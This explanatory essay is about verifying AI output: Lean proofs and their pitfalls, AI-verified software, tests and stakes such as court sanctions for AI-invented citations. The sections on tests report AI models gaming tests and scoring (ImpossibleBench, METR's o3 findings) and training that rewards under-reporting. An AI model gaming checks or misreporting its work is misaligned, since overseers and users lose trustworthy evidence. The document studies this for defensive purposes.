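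Tailored job proposals stopped working as a signal when they became similarly easy to write, because weak applicants could now produce them too. Formal proofs still separate true statements from false ones even when they take almost no effort to produce. AI has made true statements far easier to prove, but a false statement still has no proof, provided that the axioms are consistent and the kernel works.

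### Two proofs that few people have read

OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture in the autumn of 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, which in practice means no efficient method can do it. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum.

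The proof comes with Lean code. But the day after its release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. In text messages he published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she called the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". Anyone who judged the paper by its prose and references would have rejected a correct proof.

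A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed in November. The conjecture concerns how many edges one may have to follow to get from one corner to another on a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, three are always enough. Gil Kalai, who had led an online collaboration on the problem in 2010, explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that the conjecture limited this number to a polynomial in the number of faces and the dimension. The disproof constructs shapes that exceed any such limit.

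In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says she had not looked at the disproof of the conjecture but believed it because it had a Lean certificate. She is an expert on the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems that moves from corner to corner of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The disproof means that a version of the method that visits only exact corners can't always be fast.

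She also explains why this matters little in practice. Real software uses tricks that the idealised version leaves out, such as slightly shifting the problem's limits. The smallest shape in the construction has a dimension of 10^(10^19), a figure she got by asking an AI system. The Lean certificate supports the disproof but not that number, which rests only on the system's answer. Huiberts makes the difference clear by saying where each came from.

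### What Lean leaves to people

A paper's claim to be "checked in Lean" needs some checking of its own. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask, especially about AI-generated code:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
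4. Does a second kernel agree?

#### The statement

The Xena Project gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any proof of it.

A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it happens to be true and easy to prove. If somebody accidentally gives a theorem two conditions that can't both hold, the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved in one line. The kernel will accept the proof, and only a person who reads the statement will notice the mistake.

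Even a theorem's statement can be very long. Axiom Math formally proved the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. Understanding what the proof establishes requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable because a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably have made the theorem false. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a theorem that is easy to weaken by accident, since the weakened version could still be true and provable.

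#### Which parts have a formal version

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared in a collection of 722 papers from OpenAI, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Fortnow (2026) reports in *OpenAI Math Collection* that OpenAI warned in its notes that some results without a formal version "could have issues", and that it has since retracted three of those papers over a sign error.

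OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is also partly formal. It gives a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers draw further conclusions, such as that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

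A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can repair or replace a bad step, and Lean will accept the result. This matters to readers who want to reuse the written method rather than just know whether the theorem is true.

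Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong.

#### The code, the axioms and the checker

Small files are easy to compile, but when Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine.

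Lean can print the axioms that a proof rests on, so a reader can see whether the author assumed something convenient. The word `sorry` in a proof marks a step the author skipped.

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because its kernel was missing a check. The proof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of a separate bug. de Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

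Paulson (2026) says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura views independent checkers more favourably, because the proof needed two unrelated bugs to get past both Lean and nanoda. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the proof. Both points are fair, and together they support using a second kernel and keeping it up to date.

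Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent.

On the evidence so far, the match between the formal statement and the claim deserves most of a reader's attention. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website that asked the four questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 claims on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also failed to compile under the newest version of Lean.

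### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also establish properties of programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method as turning tests into proofs. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash.

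The proofs cover less than "123 libraries proved secure" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes 239 proofs, each about one test program, or just under two per library on average. Each proof establishes that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. It applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

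The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. But a proof of this kind doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of processor, or parts of the library that the test program never calls. It also doesn't show that the output is correct. A date-reading library that silently swaps the day and the month can still satisfy the proof.

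Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In an earlier search for security flaws, Anthropic concentrated on memory errors because a crash makes them easy to confirm.

Proofs can also show that code behaves correctly, if someone writes down what it should do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

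Google DeepMind has proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system, for the code that processors run. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and define "secure". That is far less than the full proof, but still a lot to read carefully.

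Companies that use AI for formal verification say the difficulty has shifted from the proofs to the definitions and theorem statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that these were harder to write than the proofs, and that most of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable enough to audit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer who had Claude formalize one of Anthropic's own products and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. It accepts that the bugs were real, but points out that finding bugs this way doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

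A system with verified parts can still fail. In 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced the formal verification of the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that another program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in the system and concludes that the verification established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

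### Tests, and models that have seen them

Most software comes with tests but no proof that it is correct. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected result. Suppose a faulty program fails on 5% of the inputs it receives in use, and its test inputs are a random sample of these. The program will pass 20 tests in a row 36% of the time and 100 in a row 0.6% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for spot-checking citations.

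| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A correct program passes every test, so it is about 2.8 times as likely to pass 20 random tests as a program that fails on 5% of inputs, and about 170 times as likely to pass 100. Detecting a rarer fault, such as one that affects 0.1% of inputs, takes far more tests, and an attacker looking for those inputs won't choose at random.

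The calculation assumes that the program's faults are unrelated to the choice of tests. A model that has seen the tests can write a program that handles only those inputs. That program passes every test however often it fails on other inputs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 regardless of the number of tests.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from passing tests, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a model keeps rewriting its program until it passes, and produces ten faulty versions, each failing on a different random 5% of inputs. The chance that at least one of them passes the same 20 tests is 99%, compared with about 6% for 100 tests. Training on test results repeats this selection many thousands of times, and the model learns whatever made programs pass.

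*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests without doing the task. It uses programming tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by disobeying the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. Hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero.

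METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), found that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks this is probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of seeing the scoring program than the experiment with hidden tests. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the rates may be quite different today.

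The reader's best protection is a set of tests that the model has not seen and cannot edit, with expected results from another source. If the model wrote both the program and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task will probably appear in both. Someone who orders a payroll program can work out a few payslips by hand, including one for an unusual case, such as an employee who joined mid-month, and withhold them from the model until the program is finished.

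The same precaution works for proofs. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic software (not Axiom Math), lets AI agents work on Lean proofs for long periods. A separate program checks that the theorem they prove is the one people approved, so an agent can't succeed by proving a different one.

### Where the errors go

These cases suggest that training against a checker generally preserves the property it checks and shifts errors to whatever it doesn't check. A wrong output that passes the check gets full reward, so if such outputs are easier to produce than correct ones, training will make them more common.

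The best support comes from two experiments described earlier. Kirchner and colleagues found that a solver's explanations became unintelligible when the reward depended only on its answers. Wen and colleagues found that faults in a model's programs became harder to spot when the reward depended only on simple tests.

The evidence from formal proofs is weaker. The 38 Lean files without the paper's main theorem and the 13 overstated claims on one website show that errors survive in what Lean doesn't check, but not that training caused them. In OpenAI's case, the more likely reason is that it published some formalizations before they were finished.

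Some evidence also goes against the principle as stated. The checked property isn't always left intact, since the false Collatz proof got through the kernel itself. The principle holds only if the checker is sound and the model can't tamper with it. Checking one property also doesn't always push errors elsewhere, because having to state exactly what a program does exposes many kinds of mistakes. While trying to prove the absence of crashes, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz tests had missed, and OpenNET reports that some of them were logic errors.

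The principle is still useful for deciding what to check. Rereading the steps of a proof is a waste of time once the kernel has accepted it, so it is better to study the statement. For a program that has passed its tests, it is better to try inputs unlike the tested ones.

### Questions without an artifact

People ask AI systems many questions that no machine-checkable artifact could settle, such as whether a company will still exist in ten years, whether an apology sounds sincere, or what caused a particular war. Even the answer to a simple factual question, such as who signed a treaty, depends on outside records, and a person has to decide whether to believe them. A machine also can't check whether a formal statement captures what somebody wanted, so every machine check depends on human judgment at some point.

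A question of this kind often contains a part that a machine can check. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to give a child can redo the multiplication of dose by body weight on a calculator, but that won't show whether the medicine suits this child. An error in that judgment would do more harm than one in the arithmetic.

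## Asking who pays for an error

When no machine can check an answer, a reader can still ask who would lose something if it proved wrong. The model loses nothing, since its training is usually over by the time a reader finds the mistake. But a lawyer who files the answer in court, an author who publishes it or a company that sells it may suffer for the error. If they could have checked the answer first, their willingness to vouch for it is some evidence that it is correct.

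### How a stake restores the difference in cost

Suppose two firms sell AI translations, and each can promise customers €1,000 for any document with a serious mistake. One firm has an expert check every document, and 1% still contain a serious mistake. The other firm doesn't check its documents, and 20% contain one. Customers will pay €50 more for a document that comes with the promise. If both firms make the promise, the careful firm pays out €10 per document on average and gains €40, while the careless firm pays out €200 and loses €150. Only the careful firm has reason to make the promise, so customers can use it to tell which firm's translations are more reliable.

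If customers notice only one mistake in five, the average payouts fall to €2 and €40, and both firms gain by promising. Cutting the payment from €1,000 to €200 has the same effect. A stake therefore works only if people notice errors and can trace them to whoever made the promise, and if the expected loss is greater than the cost of checking.

| Stake | What the sender can lose | When it stops informing |
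|---|---|---|
| Signature | Money, a licence, a good name | People sign without checking |
| Warranty | A refund or damages | The terms exclude the errors that matter |
| Deposit | Money handed over in advance | Nobody independent decides who keeps it |
| Track record | Future work | The sender can start again under a new name |

### Invented cases in court

Courts meet these conditions better than most places. Every filing has a name on it, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can impose penalties for them.

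The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed a copy from October and found that of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

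Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158, possibly including some of the same entries, record a sum of money. These sums include awards of the other side's costs. The median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000.

Penalties vary in severity. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case by ruling against his side and to order him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court where the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

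Courts are often more lenient with lawyers who admit an error promptly. In one case that Vaquill cites, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency reduces the penalty for errors, but it also exposes more of them.

People without a lawyer seldom pay a fine. In a copy of Charlotin's database from early May 2026, 28 of the 50 latest entries involve people representing themselves, and none of those 28 has a monetary penalty. Nine of the 18 entries involving lawyers have one. People representing themselves still have a great deal at stake, since they can lose the argument by citing an invented case. But a stake encourages checking only by people who are able to check, and many of these litigants probably don't know how to check a legal citation or that they need to.

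*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that shows whether an American case exists. Someone still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument.

### A prosecutor's nonexistent case

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. The High Court said of *R v J* in its judgment of 29 October that "this decision does not exist" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

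The prosecutor, who works for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers objected that the decision did not contain the principles she had drawn from it. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, because they rejected the criticisms of the principles themselves. They announced no action against her.

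They also did not explain where the case came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) notes that the judgment doesn't mention AI. The *Guardian* understands that the case came from an AI summary in an internet search.

This error was easy to trace, but it became known only after the CPS disclosed the record in October, almost six months after the decision. The court imposed no penalty for it. The boy was the person most exposed to the mistake, and he could not check the record until the CPS disclosed it.

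In an earlier CPS case, several readers missed an error. *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026) describes two nonexistent cases in a document the CPS prepared for an extradition appeal in June 2025. A barrister's document repeated them nine days later, and nobody noticed them when another judge gave permission for the appeal. The barrister and the opposing lawyers separately raised the problem in early 2026, shortly before the hearing.

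The CPS said that AI had probably produced the citations but blamed the lawyer who failed to check them. It reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found no similar errors. The judge accepted the CPS's apology. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports no sign that the judge had applied the High Court's 2025 guidance on whether to take further action. It also quotes the barrister Matthew Lee, who warns that when a citation appears more than once, readers may assume someone has already checked it.

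### Why counts rose despite sanctions

The number of recorded cases grew quickly in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712 in late December, about 90% of them from that year. The quarterly figures have fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

Late additions could account for much of this fall. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the November total leaves 944 older cases, a third more than the 712 known at the end of 2025. If the third quarter of 2026 also grows by a third, it will reach about 500 and the decline up to that point will disappear. But that quarter already included nearly eight weeks of late additions, so it may grow less.

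Lee's list of UK cases had 76 entries when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) in early September, and 100 in late October. It includes suspected and disputed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a stricter search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

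Greater use of AI probably explains much of the growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara, California, that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share is uncertain, because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. But when use grows this much, invented cases can become more common even if each user becomes more careful.

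Better detection also raises the count. Charlotin started his database only in April 2025, and opposing lawyers now know to search for citations that look odd. None of these sources measures how many more errors this has revealed.

Some evidence also suggests that deterrence is weak. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026, long after a New York judge's fine for invented cases made headlines in 2023. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that this publicity would warn off other lawyers, but he later called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). The chance of exposure may also seem small. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates one documented incident for every 41,000 American court cases filed since 2023. This figure is a poor measure of the risk to a careless user, because it covers only errors that someone caught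 and includes the many cases in which nobody used AI.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, and how that share changes when a court raises its penalties. A count of incidents can't show this. Even a real decline wouldn't prove that sanctions work, since Charlotin attributes the recent fall largely to better AI models and tools.

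The remaining errors may be harder to catch. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as observing that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs sometimes concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments. A judge can easily punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case, but proving that a lawyer didn't think an argument through is much harder.

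### Signatures that become routine

A signature is useful evidence only if people check before they sign. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes three lawyers whose Delaware brief contained invented authorities. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute. Sparing him the fine may have been fair, but a reader who saw his name on the brief would have overestimated how much he had checked.

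Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* calls such documents "the work of a bot concealed by a bar number". A witness's signature can become a formality too. In one of the English cases that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The officer lost their frontline role, but the statement had already reached the court.

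A more specific promise is harder to sign out of habit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule gives lawyers a definite task and makes it harder for them to claim they misunderstood. People can still sign the promise without reading, so it needs occasional audits. Outside court, a reader can ask the person who signed an AI-assisted report which claims they checked and how. An answer such as "I opened all 12 sources and found the passages" is much better evidence than a name on the cover.

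### Publishers, employers and AI providers

Scholarly papers have named authors, and a journal can penalize them for invented references by retracting the paper. But the audits described earlier found that papers with invented references have still become more common. The threat of retraction is weak mainly because these references can go unnoticed, since few readers look up every reference and each co-author may assume that another has done it.

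A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare refund. This liability gives companies some reason to test their chatbots, although small payouts may be cheaper than thorough testing.

AI providers usually promise much less. Under their standard consumer terms, they typically supply the service "as is" and tell users to check its output. Several large providers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. This puts the provider's money at risk if the text draws a copyright claim, but not if it is inaccurate.

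A model's lack of a general accuracy warranty is weak evidence that it is unreliable. A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes ten million errors in a billion answers, and the provider can't know how much harm each error might do. A warranty is more practical for a narrow task with a clear test, such as copying the totals from invoices into a spreadsheet. A buyer should check which errors it covers, who decides whether an error occurred, and the most the seller will pay.

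Insurance can make a seller's promise to pay for errors more credible because the money will be there. It also shifts the loss away from the seller, who then has less reason to check the output. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by making the seller pay the first part of every claim or by raising the premium after errors.

### Small payments on job platforms

Two experiments on online job platforms tested whether a small payment can make a signal informative. LaMontagne summarises them in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, written for the MIT initiative whose researchers took part. In the first, workers could bid platform coins for one of the top three places on an employer's list of applicants. The researchers randomly varied whether employers could see that a worker had paid.

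Paying to promote an application raised a worker's chance of being hired by 40.8%. About four-fifths of the gain came from the higher position and one-fifth from the label, so the label alone raised the chance by roughly 8%. Workers paid to promote only 17% to 18% of their applications, and employers who could see the label were more likely to hire the same worker again. This suggests that the payment helped employers find good matches.

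The second experiment dealt with availability. Workers could already state for free how many hours they had, and 88.6% claimed at least 30 a week, however busy they were. Those who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations barely more often than those who claimed less. The researchers then offered workers an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week and showed it to about half of 84,425 employers, chosen at random. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts.

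The badge probably works because a busy worker gains little from invitations they will have to refuse, so even a thirty-cent fee isn't worth paying. Two years later, workers who rented the badge were getting about 50% more invitations than other workers, but some of that gap must reflect the better records they had before renting it.

A fee of this kind shows that a worker wants a job or has time for it. It would not show that an AI answer is correct, because a supplier could pay for a "verified" label on every answer, right or wrong. A deposit that the supplier loses when an answer proves wrong would be more informative.

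Fees and deposits can favour the wealthy. A rich but careless sender may hardly notice a €500 deposit that a careful sender with little money can't afford, which is unfair and weakens the signal. One remedy is to ration the signal instead of selling it. LaMontagne describes a pilot in which the recruitment software company Greenhouse gave each candidate a limited number of flags for marking a "dream job". Penalising only errors is also better for poor but careful people than charging everyone a fee, though a $3,000 fine still hurts a lawyer working alone more than a large firm.

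### Past reviews and new model versions

A track record takes time to build, though it requires no money up front. Cui and colleagues found that after Freelancer.com introduced its proposal-writing tool, the correlation between workers' review scores and employers' replies rose by 5%, far less than the correlation for tailored letters fell. Employers therefore seem to have replaced only a little of the information they lost. The platform also uses review scores to order its list of applicants, so a high score may attract replies partly by moving a worker up the list. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who can no longer make up for a lack of reviews with a careful letter.

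A freelancer's good reviews are evidence of past work and also something the freelancer can lose. An AI model's record is only evidence, since the model doesn't suffer if its ratings fall. The record also covers only one version of the model. In the citation tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 had a lower support score than GPT-5.2, so a buyer who relied on the older result would have expected too much of the newer model.

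The provider carries its reputation from one version to the next and can lose customers if a new model is worse. But customers have to notice the decline and connect it to the new model, which is difficult if the provider doesn't tell them about the change. A business customer can ask for a contract that requires notice before any change and lets it keep the old version for a while.

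## Choosing what to check, and retesting signals when models change

Few readers have time to apply all of these checks to every answer. Someone with an hour to spare should first identify the claims their decision depends on, then look for signs that any of those claims are doubtful.

### A memo with 40 claims

In this invented example, a housing association asks an AI system whether to replace the gas boilers in its flats with heat pumps. The system answers in a memo that the pumps will pay for themselves in ten years, because each one costs €12,000, a grant covers €4,000 of that, and each flat saves €800 a year on energy. The memo contains 40 cited claims, and checking one takes about six minutes, so the association can check ten in an hour.

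1. **List the claims the decision depends on.** For each claim, ask whether the recommendation would survive if it were false. Thirty of the claims, on matters such as the history of heat pumps and policy in other countries, could all be wrong without affecting the decision. The other ten are decisive.
2. **Pick the cheapest informative check for each.** A check is informative if it would probably come out differently for a false claim. Opening a link takes seconds, but the page usually exists either way. The association's own energy bills show how much heat the flats use, and they are quicker to consult than the source the memo cites.
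3. **Record each claim as verified, rejected or unresolved.** A claim is unresolved if the reader couldn't complete the check. Without this third label, unfinished checks tend to end up as "verified".

| Decisive claim | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The grant is €4,000 per flat | Read the scheme's rules | Rejected: it covers only owner-occupied houses |
| The pump gives 4 units of heat per unit of electricity all winter | Find the figure in the cited test | Rejected: the test was run only at 7°C |
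| Each flat uses 10,000 kWh of heat a year | Compare with the bills | Verified |
| The street's power cable can carry the extra load | Ask the grid operator | Unresolved: no reply yet |

The other six decisive claims pass. A pump takes about 22 years to pay for itself without the grant and with a more realistic winter efficiency, which cuts the saving to €550 a year. If pumps last 18 years, the recommendation is wrong. Even if the recommendation were right, the association would still need an answer about the cable before ordering anything.

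Checking the ten decisive claims finds both unsupported ones. Checking ten of the 40 claims at random would leave both among the 30 unchecked claims 56% of the time, or (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), and would find both only 6% of the time.

These figures assume that readers notice when a claim they check is unsupported. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a catch rate of one third, even a reader who checked all ten decisive claims would miss both errors 44% of the time. Comparing one sentence with one passage is probably easier than reviewing a whole message, but it still takes care.

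### What random checks are for

To estimate the memo's overall error rate, a reader needs to check claims chosen at random. Two of the ten decisive claims failed, a rate of 20%, but if the other 30 are sound, the rate for the whole memo is 5%.

One memo is too short for a good estimate, but the association can combine results from many memos. If it gets 50 such memos and checks two random claims in each, it will have 100 results. Five failures would put the error rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 11%. After those two checks, the reader has time in the hour to check eight decisive claims. If the reader picks the eight at random from the ten, they find at least one of the two errors 98% of the time, and both 62% of the time.

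A random check that finds no errors can be weak evidence that a single document is free of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a text that is equally likely to contain no errors or a known number of them. If that number is two and ten random claims out of 40 pass, the chance that the text is free of errors rises from 50% to only 64% by their formula. Reaching 80% would take 20 passing checks.

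They also tested the formula on texts assembled from claims that fact-checkers had already labelled. When five claims were checked and flawed texts contained two errors, a ten-claim text that passed had an 82% chance of being sound, but an 80-claim text that passed had only a 53% chance. Adding true claims makes a flawed text more likely to pass, so a pass becomes less informative. This is a good reason to ask for a memo that contains only the decisive claims.

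The reader should also list the decisive claims without relying on the model. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a rule under which auditors check the factors that a model reports as important. Training under this rule can reward under-reporting, because auditors don't check factors that the model rates at zero. The paper proposes a minimum rate of checks that doesn't depend on what the model reports. For a memo, a few random checks serve the same purpose.

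### Signals that share a cause

A reader who has no time left to check the other 30 claims may rely on signals such as high stated confidence or a repeated answer. Multiplying their likelihood ratios exaggerates the evidence if the signals have a common cause.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 800 are right. 90% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones come with high confidence, a likelihood ratio of 3. A second attempt gives the same answer for the same percentages of right and wrong claims, so that signal's ratio is also 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, which is correct only if the signals are unrelated, as in the first row below.

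| Relation between the two signals | Right claims with both | Wrong claims with both | Chance right with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 648 | 18 | 97.3% |
| Partly related | 672 | 48 | 93.3% |
| Always appear together | 720 | 60 | 92.3% |

A claim with only one known signal is already 92.3% likely to be right, so the second signal adds only one percentage point in the middle row. Someone who multiplied would expect 2.7% of these claims to be wrong, but 6.7% are.

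The middle row is the realistic one for these two signals. A model that has learned a popular misconception will state it confidently and repeat it when asked again. A reader with labelled answers can account for this overlap by counting how often right and wrong answers have *both* signals. Without such data, it is safer to count only the strongest signal from each cause. Confidence and repetition both come from what the model has learned, while a passage in an official record or the association's energy bills would be separate evidence.

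### Why relying on a signal weakens it

A measured likelihood ratio can also go out of date because people use it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". This is the original form of Goodhart's law, which people often shorten to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

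*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains when and why this happens. In its model, senders differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their *gaming ability*, which is how far they will push the measure up when there is something to gain. The decision-maker wants to know the natural action. For example, websites differ in how relevant they are to a search and in how skilled their owners are at raising their rankings.

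A measure loses information when some senders inflate it more than others, because a high reading may then come from either quality or gaming. If every sender inflated it equally, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation and lose no information.

In their simplest example, quality and gaming ability have the same variance and are unrelated. The measure equals quality plus *w* times gaming ability, where *w* is the weight the decision-maker gives the measure. Data collected before anyone games the measure justify a weight of 1. Once the decision-maker uses a weight of *w*, new data justify a weight of only 1/(1 + *w*²). Using a weight of 1 therefore lowers the justified weight to 0.5. Adopting 0.5 reduces gaming, so the next data justify 0.8, and repeated corrections settle at about 0.68.

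| Weight on the measure | Weight the resulting data justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (trust the old data) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (keep correcting) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The last column follows from their formula, (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴, after a correction for average inflation. In this example, trusting the old data is as bad as ignoring the measure. Updating the weight to 0.68 gives most of the improvement, but the best weight is slightly lower because the reduction in gaming more than makes up for the little information lost.

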